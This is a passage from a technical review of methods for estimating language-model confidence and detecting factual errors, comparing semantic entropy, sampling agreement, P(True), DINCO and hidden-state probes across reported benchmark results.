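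For the award question, the group of three contributes −0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.36. The two groups of two contribute 0.32 each and the three single answers 0.23 each, for a total of 1.70. This high entropy correctly marks "Geoffrey Hinton" as unreliable. "Sydney" gets an entropy of 0, the best possible score. A right answer that appeared nine times out of ten would have an entropy of 0.33 and rank below it.

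Taking more samples does not solve this, because a model that has answered "Sydney" ten times will probably answer "Sydney" again. On TriviaQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin raised the number of samples from 10 to 100 and found almost no improvement.

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged the answer, although both agree with the reference answer, 1998.

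Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. One of the five question sets was math, so the result is not only about recall. Farquhar and colleagues aimed only to detect errors that change from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations, and say that the method does not help with consistent errors. Because the method worked well, they concluded that confabulations were a main category of error. Their models date from 2023, and the share of errors that are confabulations may have changed since then. In the 99-question TriviaQA study, newer models repeated 6 of their 17 errors in every fresh answer.

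The price is ten generations in place of one, plus the comparisons of meaning.

### Results on small and large models

The choice of signal can make a large difference. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the on-device language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use. Developers can't see the model's token probabilities, so the audit compared signals that need only text. On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and had an AUROC of 0.529. Response length had an AUROC of 0.513, and agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.749.

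Three open models of about the same size as Apple's gave similar results. On a larger set that also included multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.47 for Apple's model and between 0.47 and 0.52 for the open models.

Pandey and colleagues then used the five samples to decide when to abstain. On 103 factual questions, the system at first gave 44 right and 59 wrong answers (counts calculated from their percentages). With the agreement rule, it gave 24 right and 5 wrong answers and abstained on the other 74. The rule removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, but it also lost nearly half of the right answers and needed five times as many generations.

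Sampling does not always work best, however. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on five models in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The table gives some of their AUROC values for TriviaQA when models answered without writing out reasoning. Deg, one of the two methods with the best overall rank, scores the pairwise similarity of the sampled answers.

| Signal | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
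|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Verbalized probability | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

P(True) is the best of these signals on Qwen3 4B, where both it and token probability beat the sampling methods by about 0.10 with a fraction of the computation. But P(True) is no better than chance on Llama 3.2 3B, so anyone choosing a signal has to test it on the model they plan to use.

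Results can differ widely between studies even for the same model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, also on TriviaQA questions, and P(True) scored 0.826, compared with 0.49 in the other study. Token probability scored 0.764, compared with 0.60. The model version, the prompt or the grading could explain these gaps. Sampling agreement hardly differed, with 0.808 in their study and 0.81 for semantic entropy in the other, so it may depend less on such details.

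The methods did worst on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the comparison. Ou and colleagues could test only seven methods on it, all based on its text output, and these had AUROC values between 0.48 and 0.58 on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that the model gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked the same question, whether that answer was right or wrong. Most pairs of right and wrong answers would then have equal or nearly equal confidence scores.

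### Confidence before and after answering

Much of a model's confidence score may reflect the question rather than the particular answer the score is meant to assess. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separated the two by asking the model for its confidence twice. The first prompt showed only the question and told the model not to solve it. The second also showed the model's own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was right.

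On 750 TriviaQA questions, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.04 to 0.05 higher after they answered than before. Each AUROC value has a margin of error of about 0.05, as large as the gains. Ignoring that error, GPT-5.4's AUROC before answering was already about 63% as far above chance as its AUROC after answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was about 77%. The values match the recall figures from Kale's other paper in the previous section, so they are probably not independent evidence.

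A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it judges only the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions whose chance of a right answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score equal to that chance, which ignored the answer given, had an AUROC of 0.83 and perfect calibration. Such a score could help a system decide which questions to avoid, but it would rate "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally as answers to a question about Australia's capital.

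Xia and colleagues also tested ten real methods, including token probability, verbalized confidence and P(True), on 11 language models. For each question, they compared the scores that a method gave to answers with different meanings. With most methods, these scores differed very little.

Kale also looked at which errors came with high confidence. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong responses from several kinds of task into knowledge gaps, reasoning failures and hallucinated knowledge. Hallucinated answers had the highest average confidence, 0.84 before answering and 0.76 afterward. Some of the difference follows from the definitions, because an answer counted as hallucinated only if the model made up facts "confidently", and answers that openly hedged counted as knowledge gaps.

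### Why stated confidence can follow the decision to answer

A stated confidence of 90% may reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, rather than a 90% chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this idea. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The request for confidence did not mention this later choice.

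Kumaran then calculated two AUROC values for the same confidence ratings. The first measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second measured how well they separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The second value was 0.16 higher on average across eight models and several prompts. For token probability, the two values were about equal.

This gap could appear even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose the model withholds any answer it rates below 60%. Its confidence would then predict perfectly whether it withholds an answer, because confidence determines that decision, but would still predict correctness poorly.

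To test whether stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer and removed the part of stated confidence that it could account for. If the hypothesis were true, the remainder would predict nothing. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 on the ten-class scale. It did not predict correctness, where the median AUROC was 0.49, about chance.

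Experiments on the hidden states of one of these models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, support the same conclusion. Kumaran took a direction in those states linked to the model's stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token probability, and shifted the states along what remained. This changed how often the model withheld answers.

If this explanation is right, rescaling the stated confidence numbers cannot make them much more useful for finding errors, because they partly measure something other than whether the answer is correct. Teaching models when to sound cautious during training might produce such a signal without making it closely track correctness, but Kumaran did not test where the signal comes from.

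These four models chose from lists of answers, even on SimpleQA, which Kumaran converted to four-option multiple choice. The gap could be larger or smaller when a model has to recall a name on its own. Token probability is also less useful for models that reason at length before answering. In those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

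### How DINCO discounts confidence

One cause of overconfidence is that a model may assign a claim a higher probability simply because the prompt contains it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might assign a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the ratings are too high.

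Their method, DINCO (short for "distractor-normalized coherence"), uses such contradictions to correct the score:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates several alternative answers, called distractors.
3. It rates its own answer and each distractor in separate requests, so that it can't simply make the ratings add up to 100%.
4. A small language model compares the distractors. Those that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer count for less.
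5. The rating of the answer is divided by the total:

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the rating of the answer, cᵢ the rating of distractor i, and wᵢ its weight from step 4. The "max" prevents the division from raising the confidence when the total is below 1. The final score is the average of the formula's result and sampling agreement.

Suppose a model rates its answer at 0.9 and three distinct distractors at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The total is 3.0, so the normalized confidence falls to 0.3. If it had rated each distractor at 0.02, the total would be 0.96 and the confidence would stay at 0.9.

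The next table gives Wang and Stengel-Eskin's AUROC values. The ratings in step 3 are P(True) values. DINCO used five distractors and five samples, and sampling agreement alone used ten samples.

| Questions | Model | P(True) | Token probability | Sampling agreement | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.720 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
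| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.702 | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

On TriviaQA, DINCO beat the best single signal in the table by 0.03 to 0.06. On SimpleQA, it did slightly worse than token probability, which takes much less computation, but it was better calibrated. For GPT-4.1, its expected calibration error there was 0.089, compared with 0.263 for token probability. In a test with Qwen3 8B, DINCO required 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement.

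### What combining signals adds

DINCO's gains on TriviaQA show that two signals together can beat either one. How much they gain depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose n signals each have the same AUROC, their scores follow the equal bell curves used earlier, and any two have a correlation of ρ among right answers and also among wrong ones. Averaging them gives

combined AUROC = Φ(z × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

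where z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC of one signal. If each signal scores 0.80, z is about 0.84, and the results are as follows.

| Correlation between signals | Two signals | Four signals | Unlimited signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Four independent signals would be enough to reach 0.95. If the signals had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, no number of them could get past 0.88. Reaching 0.95 would require a correlation below about 0.26, which would be hard to get from signals that all come from the same model answering the same question.

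Combining stated confidence with another signal often gives only a small measured gain. Kumaran tested how much stated confidence adds to token probability in the four models that did not reason step by step. The ratings' unique contribution was typically about 2% of what all the signals together could explain about correctness. In the audit of Apple's model, combining stated confidence with a count of hedging and checking phrases gave an AUROC of 0.555, compared with 0.529 and 0.543 for the two signals separately.

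Averaging a good confidence score with a weak one can make it worse. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version of DINCO that needs no token probabilities and uses the model's stated numbers instead of P(True). On SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, the normalized numbers had an AUROC of 0.607. Averaging them with sampling agreement gave 0.605, far below the 0.750 for agreement alone with ten samples. But the average was better calibrated, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have chosen the score that was worse at finding mistakes.

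Errors that a model repeats consistently are the hardest to catch by combining confidence scores. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, that answer has a high token probability and full agreement across samples, and the model may well rate it highly too. Averaging these scores still leaves it near the top of the ranking. DINCO can lower its score if the model also rates "Canberra" highly, but not if the model rejects "Canberra".

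## Confidence read from the model's internal activity

When a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for Australia's capital, nothing in its text reveals the mistake. Its hidden states might still differ from those behind a right answer, and a probe is trained to detect such differences. On factual questions, probes usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does. However, they are better at identifying which questions a model can answer than at identifying which of its answers to one question is right.

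### How a probe is built

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They ran true and false statements, such as claims about the atomic number of hydrogen, through two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements on five topics using the hidden state at the last token, then tested it on a sixth topic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got nearly the same result, an average accuracy of 0.83 for the best layer of Llama 2 7B. However, most of the false statements contained a randomly chosen wrong value, which often made them easy to reject.

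Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, studied errors in models' own responses. They applied a simpler, linear classifier to the hidden states at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as a name within a longer sentence, and detected errors better than existing techniques did.

A recent probe shows the whole procedure. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two open models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. For Qwen3-14B, they took these steps:

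1. They collected the model's responses to 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, about one per question.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. When the researchers audited 200 graded answers, they found one clear grading error.
3. They chose where to read. Of seven candidate positions, the most reliable was the last token before the answer. By then the model has finished its reasoning, which has often already named the answer. The best layer was number 24 of 40.
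4. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns the hidden state into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers, and w holds one weight for each of them. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives the answer a 0.88 probability of being right. If it is −1, the probability is 0.27. Training adjusts w and b so that answers labeled right get high probabilities and answers labeled wrong get low ones. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples, which is a risk with 5,120 weights and only 10,000 examples.

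Xi and colleagues compared 1,760 combinations of layer, penalty strength and type of hidden state on a separate set of TriviaQA questions. Then, without changing the probe further, they tested it on 1,000 new questions from each of four question sets, with ten answers per question. Three of the sets (EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA Verified) were not used in training or selection, so they test whether what the probe learned holds outside TriviaQA. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network brought no consistent improvement.

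### Scores on four question sets

The table gives the AUROC of verbalized confidence and of the probe. The 0.63 is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model | Questions | Right answers | Verbalized confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 73% | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 44% | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.63 | 0.705 |
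| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 66% | 0.669 | 0.919 |
| Ministral 3 8B | EntityQuestions | 21% | 0.734 | 0.902 |
| Ministral 3 8B | NQ-open | 37% | 0.643 | 0.816 |
| Ministral 3 8B | SimpleQA Verified | 6% | 0.531 | 0.628 |

The probe performs better in all eight comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.25. It is also much better calibrated. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B's expected calibration error was 0.529 for verbalized confidence and 0.014 for the probe.

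The probe's score of 0.948 on TriviaQA is just under 0.95, and it is much better supported than the scores from the 99-question study because Qwen3-14B gave about 2,700 wrong answers. But the probe had trained on other TriviaQA questions. On the three datasets it had not trained on, it averaged 0.815.

SimpleQA Verified gave the lowest scores for both models. The models answer so few of its questions correctly that lucky guesses may make up a good part of the right answers, and no confidence score can pick out lucky guesses. Ministral's score of 0.628 has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.68.

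Some of what the probe detects is also visible in the response. Xi and colleagues trained a second logistic regression on four simpler features: response length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probabilities. For Qwen3-14B, this regression scored 0.858 on TriviaQA but averaged 0.697 on the other three sets. The probe's advantage over these features was larger on unfamiliar questions.

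### Known questions and right answers

Ordinary AUROC mostly compares right and wrong answers to different questions, while within-question AUROC compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. The following invented scores show how much the two measures can differ.

| Question | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? | 0.95, 0.93, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.91 |
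| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.18, 0.15 |

The five right and five wrong answers make 25 right-wrong pairs. Sixteen of these combine a right answer about the novel with a wrong answer about the award, and the right answer always scores higher. Four of the other nine pairs are also in the correct order, so the ordinary AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Within each question, however, the right answer scores higher in only two of four pairs, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance. These scores would help someone decide whether to trust the model on the award at all, but not whether to choose "Michio Sugeno" or "Geoffrey Hinton".

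Xi and colleagues calculated both measures for their probes.

| Questions | Qwen3-14B, all answers | Qwen3-14B, within question | Ministral 3 8B, all answers | Ministral 3 8B, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.919 | 0.723 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.672 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.816 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.628 | 0.555 |

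Across the four sets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how often each answer appeared among the ten samples did about as well, at 0.637 and 0.669. The probe is therefore useful mainly for measuring whether the model knows the subject of a question.

This calculation could use only about a quarter of the questions, because the model's answers to each of the others were all right or all wrong. Grading mistakes also do more harm here than in an ordinary AUROC, because one misgraded answer can make a question look mixed when all ten answers are right. If one grade in 200 is wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of the questions that look mixed for Qwen3-14B would not be. Removing them would raise its score from 0.65 to only about 0.67, so grading mistakes do not explain the low score.

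This weakness limits how much a probe helps in choosing among a model's answers. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question from Qwen3-14B and kept the one with the highest probe score. That answer was right for 77.8% of the questions, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing would have scored about 10 percentage points higher than the probe.

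The training data may be partly responsible. It had about one response per question, so the probe could do well by recognizing easy questions and never had to separate two answers to the same question. Results on other tasks also suggest that a model's internal activity carries some signal about which answer to a given question is right. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles. On one set of questions, simple facts about the question together with token confidence predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model trained to read the same tokens did about as well. Much of the signal was therefore visible in the written reasoning,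 which offers more clues than a short answer from memory.

### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether models have factual knowledge that they fail to express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a score ranks the right answer higher, which is nearly the same as within-question AUROC. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computation ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

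One study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on a right and a wrong answer to each training question, using mostly facts that the model knew. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher with the probe than with P(True), the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

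One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" (the researchers had to add the second), and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Token probability ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. A probe can therefore rank the answers to one question perfectly and still score the right ones so low that a wrong answer to another question might easily score higher.

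For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

Servedio and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, answer TriviaQA questions ten times each. To remove most of the differences in difficulty, they kept only questions that a model got right about half the time, and they also dropped very short answers. A SAPLMA probe trained and tested on the remaining answers averaged only 0.56 to 0.59 accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

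Under the equal bell curves used earlier, accuracies of 0.56 to 0.59 correspond to AUROC values of roughly 0.58 to 0.63. These values are only slightly below the within-question scores of Xi and colleagues, who used newer models and a different probe.

The designs of the two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions:

- Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on the same four kinds of fact. Servedio and colleagues used open-ended trivia and tested on questions from websites that the probe had not seen.
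- A thousand samples include many answers that a model would rarely give, and these may be easier to reject. In the Servedio test, the model gave right and wrong answers about equally often.
- Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a probe beats output scores, while Servedio and colleagues asked whether it is accurate enough to be useful. A probe can pass the first test and fail the second.

In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave a right answer for 23.7% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. But the samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so this method chose a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions where a right one was available.

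The evidence for hidden knowledge may also have a flaw. All the right answers in the probe's training data matched the Wikidata spelling exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness. The probe might have learned to give higher scores to names in standard form, and the correct answers that the researchers added to the test had that form too. This probably does not explain the whole gap, but a baseline that uses only the text of the answers would show how much it matters.

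There is evidence that hidden states can contain information about the right answer that token probabilities don't reflect, at least for some models and kinds of fact. This does not mean that a probe can reliably find the right answer among those a model is likely to give.

### What a probe adds to other information

Several papers from 2026 have tested probes against stronger baselines. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using only ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on generated answers. It also warns that rough, rule-based correctness labels can create an apparent signal that survives tests on other data.

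The same paper also used a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is right. This was a cleaner test because the text of the proposed position contained no clue to the answer. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59. On long paths, which the model could not follow, both were close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54. A probe can therefore find information that the output does not show, but only if the model has computed it.

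That condition may often fail for obscure facts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of the model's hidden states with predictions from features of the question alone. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate across all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones, differences too small to distinguish from noise. According to the paper, correctness could be hard to read from hidden states because it depends partly on the world, and the model can produce an answer without representing whether it matches the world. Whether to refuse a question, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must contain that decision at some point.

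How much a probe adds also depends on how good the other signals already are. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector based on the outputs of a Qwen and a Llama model. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. For Qwen, the identifier alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 on that task, so this is another score above 0.95 that is weak evidence of a model's ability to judge its own answers.

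If a probe uses information specific to a model, it should also predict that model's correctness better from the model's own hidden states than from another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes trained to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. In standard tests, probes on other models' hidden states did about as well. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. The result concerns questions rather than particular answers, but it fits the low within-question scores. Much of what a probe learns may be how hard a question is for models in general.

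### When a model checks its own answer

Most of the probes described so far were used on models with at most 14 billion parameters, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu probed models with up to 70 billion. Outside researchers generally can't probe the leading commercial models, because the companies don't give them access to the hidden states.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. During the judging step, the researchers read the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, where the model has processed the whole answer but not yet the instruction to judge it.

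A probe on this hidden state predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other signals, which included stated confidence, token probability and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715. The hidden state therefore contains more information about the model's evaluation than its stated confidence does.

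These high values measure how well the probe predicts whether the model will accept its own answer, not whether that answer is right. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so a score that perfectly matched these judgments would have an AUROC of only 0.65 for correctness. Stated confidence and token probability did better, at 0.74 and 0.76.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested how well the probe could predict, when the model changed a wrong answer, whether the new answer would be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.614, while the other signals together scored 0.475, about chance. This is evidence that the hidden state contains a little information about whether the model has a better answer available, but far too little to identify the correctable errors reliably. Second answers raised Gemma's overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

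### Common misconceptions and new kinds of question

Probes outperform output signals most on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may repeat a popular falsehood with high confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B. They were far better than P(True) and semantic entropy on these questions, but only matched them on standard question sets.

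Cho and colleagues also found that a simple rule worked about as well as a trained probe. They reduced the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions, averaged those of the right and wrong answers separately, and scored each new answer by which average its hidden state was closer to.

The answers came from TruthfulQA rather than from the models, so the 0.97 doesn't measure recall. Word overlap alone reached 0.69 on this set in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. Cho and colleagues checked for effects of answer length and other surface features and ruled out the simplest explanations. Still, a probe trained on hundreds of popular myths might learn what a myth looks like, which would help on TruthfulQA but much less elsewhere.

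Consistent with that concern, probes trained on one question set had AUROC values of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models that had at least a billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. Orgad and colleagues had also found that probes carry over between tasks that need similar skills, but not to all tasks. Xi and colleagues' probes transferred better, perhaps because all four of their question sets ask for short facts.

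A probe that wasn't specially trained on misconceptions can miss them. In another experiment, Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, a probe trained on other such questions still gave that answer a 0.67 probability of being right, on average. One explanation, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026), is that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and a model can recall a falsehood in much the same way as a fact.

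## Wrong answers produced in the same way as right ones

Some wrong answers come from things the model did learn. If two names often appear together in training text, a model asked about one may produce the other, whether or not it answers the question. Cheang and colleagues call these mistakes associated hallucinations, and every score they tested did poorly at separating them from right answers. Even a modest share of such errors keeps AUROC below 0.95.

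### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then updates each token's hidden state separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found three steps:

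1. In the early layers, the model enriches the subject. The hidden state at the last token of the subject's name fills up with related information. For "Iron Man", the words it pointed to most strongly included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
2. In later layers, attention passes information to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives first, followed by information about the subject.
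3. The model extracts the attribute that fits the relation, usually through attention in the upper layers.

The researchers found evidence for the second step by blocking attention. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a few neighboring layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They studied only right answers, so their results don't show whether wrong ones arise in the same way.

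An example adapted from Cheang and colleagues shows how a model could produce a wrong answer in the same way as a right one. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" should recall "Honolulu". But Obama's name also appears very often near mentions of Chicago, where he taught law and began his political career. If the link to Chicago is stronger, the model may recall "Chicago" instead. The same link would produce a right answer to a question about where Obama taught law, so the recall process can look much the same in both cases.

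Other mistakes depend little on the subject. A model that has learned almost nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston might still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", simply because the sentence needs a city.

### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 12,293 fill-in prompts built from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

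JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the set of probabilities before blocking, and Q is the set after. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and ln 2, or about 0.69, if no continuation has a nonzero probability in both sets. The example below uses invented numbers and groups all other continuations together.

| Subject | Answer | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking | Divergence |
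|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Chicago | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Brenda Johnston | Portland | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The answer "Chicago" depends heavily on Obama's name, while "Portland" would be about as likely with anyone else's name. The researchers called an error associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
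|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 14% |

Cheang and colleagues used blocked attention to define the two groups of errors, so it can't also be evidence that associated errors resemble right answers. They therefore disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token as well. Both changes strongly affected right answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

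The hidden states at the last token followed the same pattern. By layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, the states for right answers had spread far apart, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means they all point in the same direction). The states for associated errors had spread just as far and overlapped with those for right answers. The states for unassociated errors stayed closer together, with an average similarity of about 0.5, probably because little information about the particular person had reached the last token.

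### How well scores detect each type

The researchers then measured how well several scores separate right answers from each type of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one type and tested it on 200 of each.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
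| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Token probability is no better than chance on associated errors. The last-token probe does better, but it still puts about three in ten Llama pairs in the wrong order.

Much of the probes' success on unassociated errors may come from detecting that the subject is an obscure person. Page views contain no information about the answer, yet for Llama, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page had an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors. On associated errors, its AUROC was 0.48, which is close to chance.

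Training a model to decline had the same difficulty. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that type, but when they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

These results come from two small models and four kinds of fact, all in fill-in form. The tests did not include verbalized confidence or P(True). The line between the two types is partly arbitrary. Some right answers must diverge less than the average right answer, so an error just under the threshold may have arisen in the same way as many right answers. A lower threshold would raise the associated share above 16% and might change how easy those errors are to detect.

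### What a mixture of errors does to AUROC

Suppose a share *s* of the wrong answers are hard to detect. A randomly chosen wrong answer is then a hard one with probability *s*, so for any fixed score

AUROC = s × AUROC on hard errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on other errors

If the hard errors look exactly like right answers, their AUROC is 0.5. If the score also detects all the other errors perfectly, the total is

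highest AUROC = 0.5s + (1 − s) = 1 − s/2

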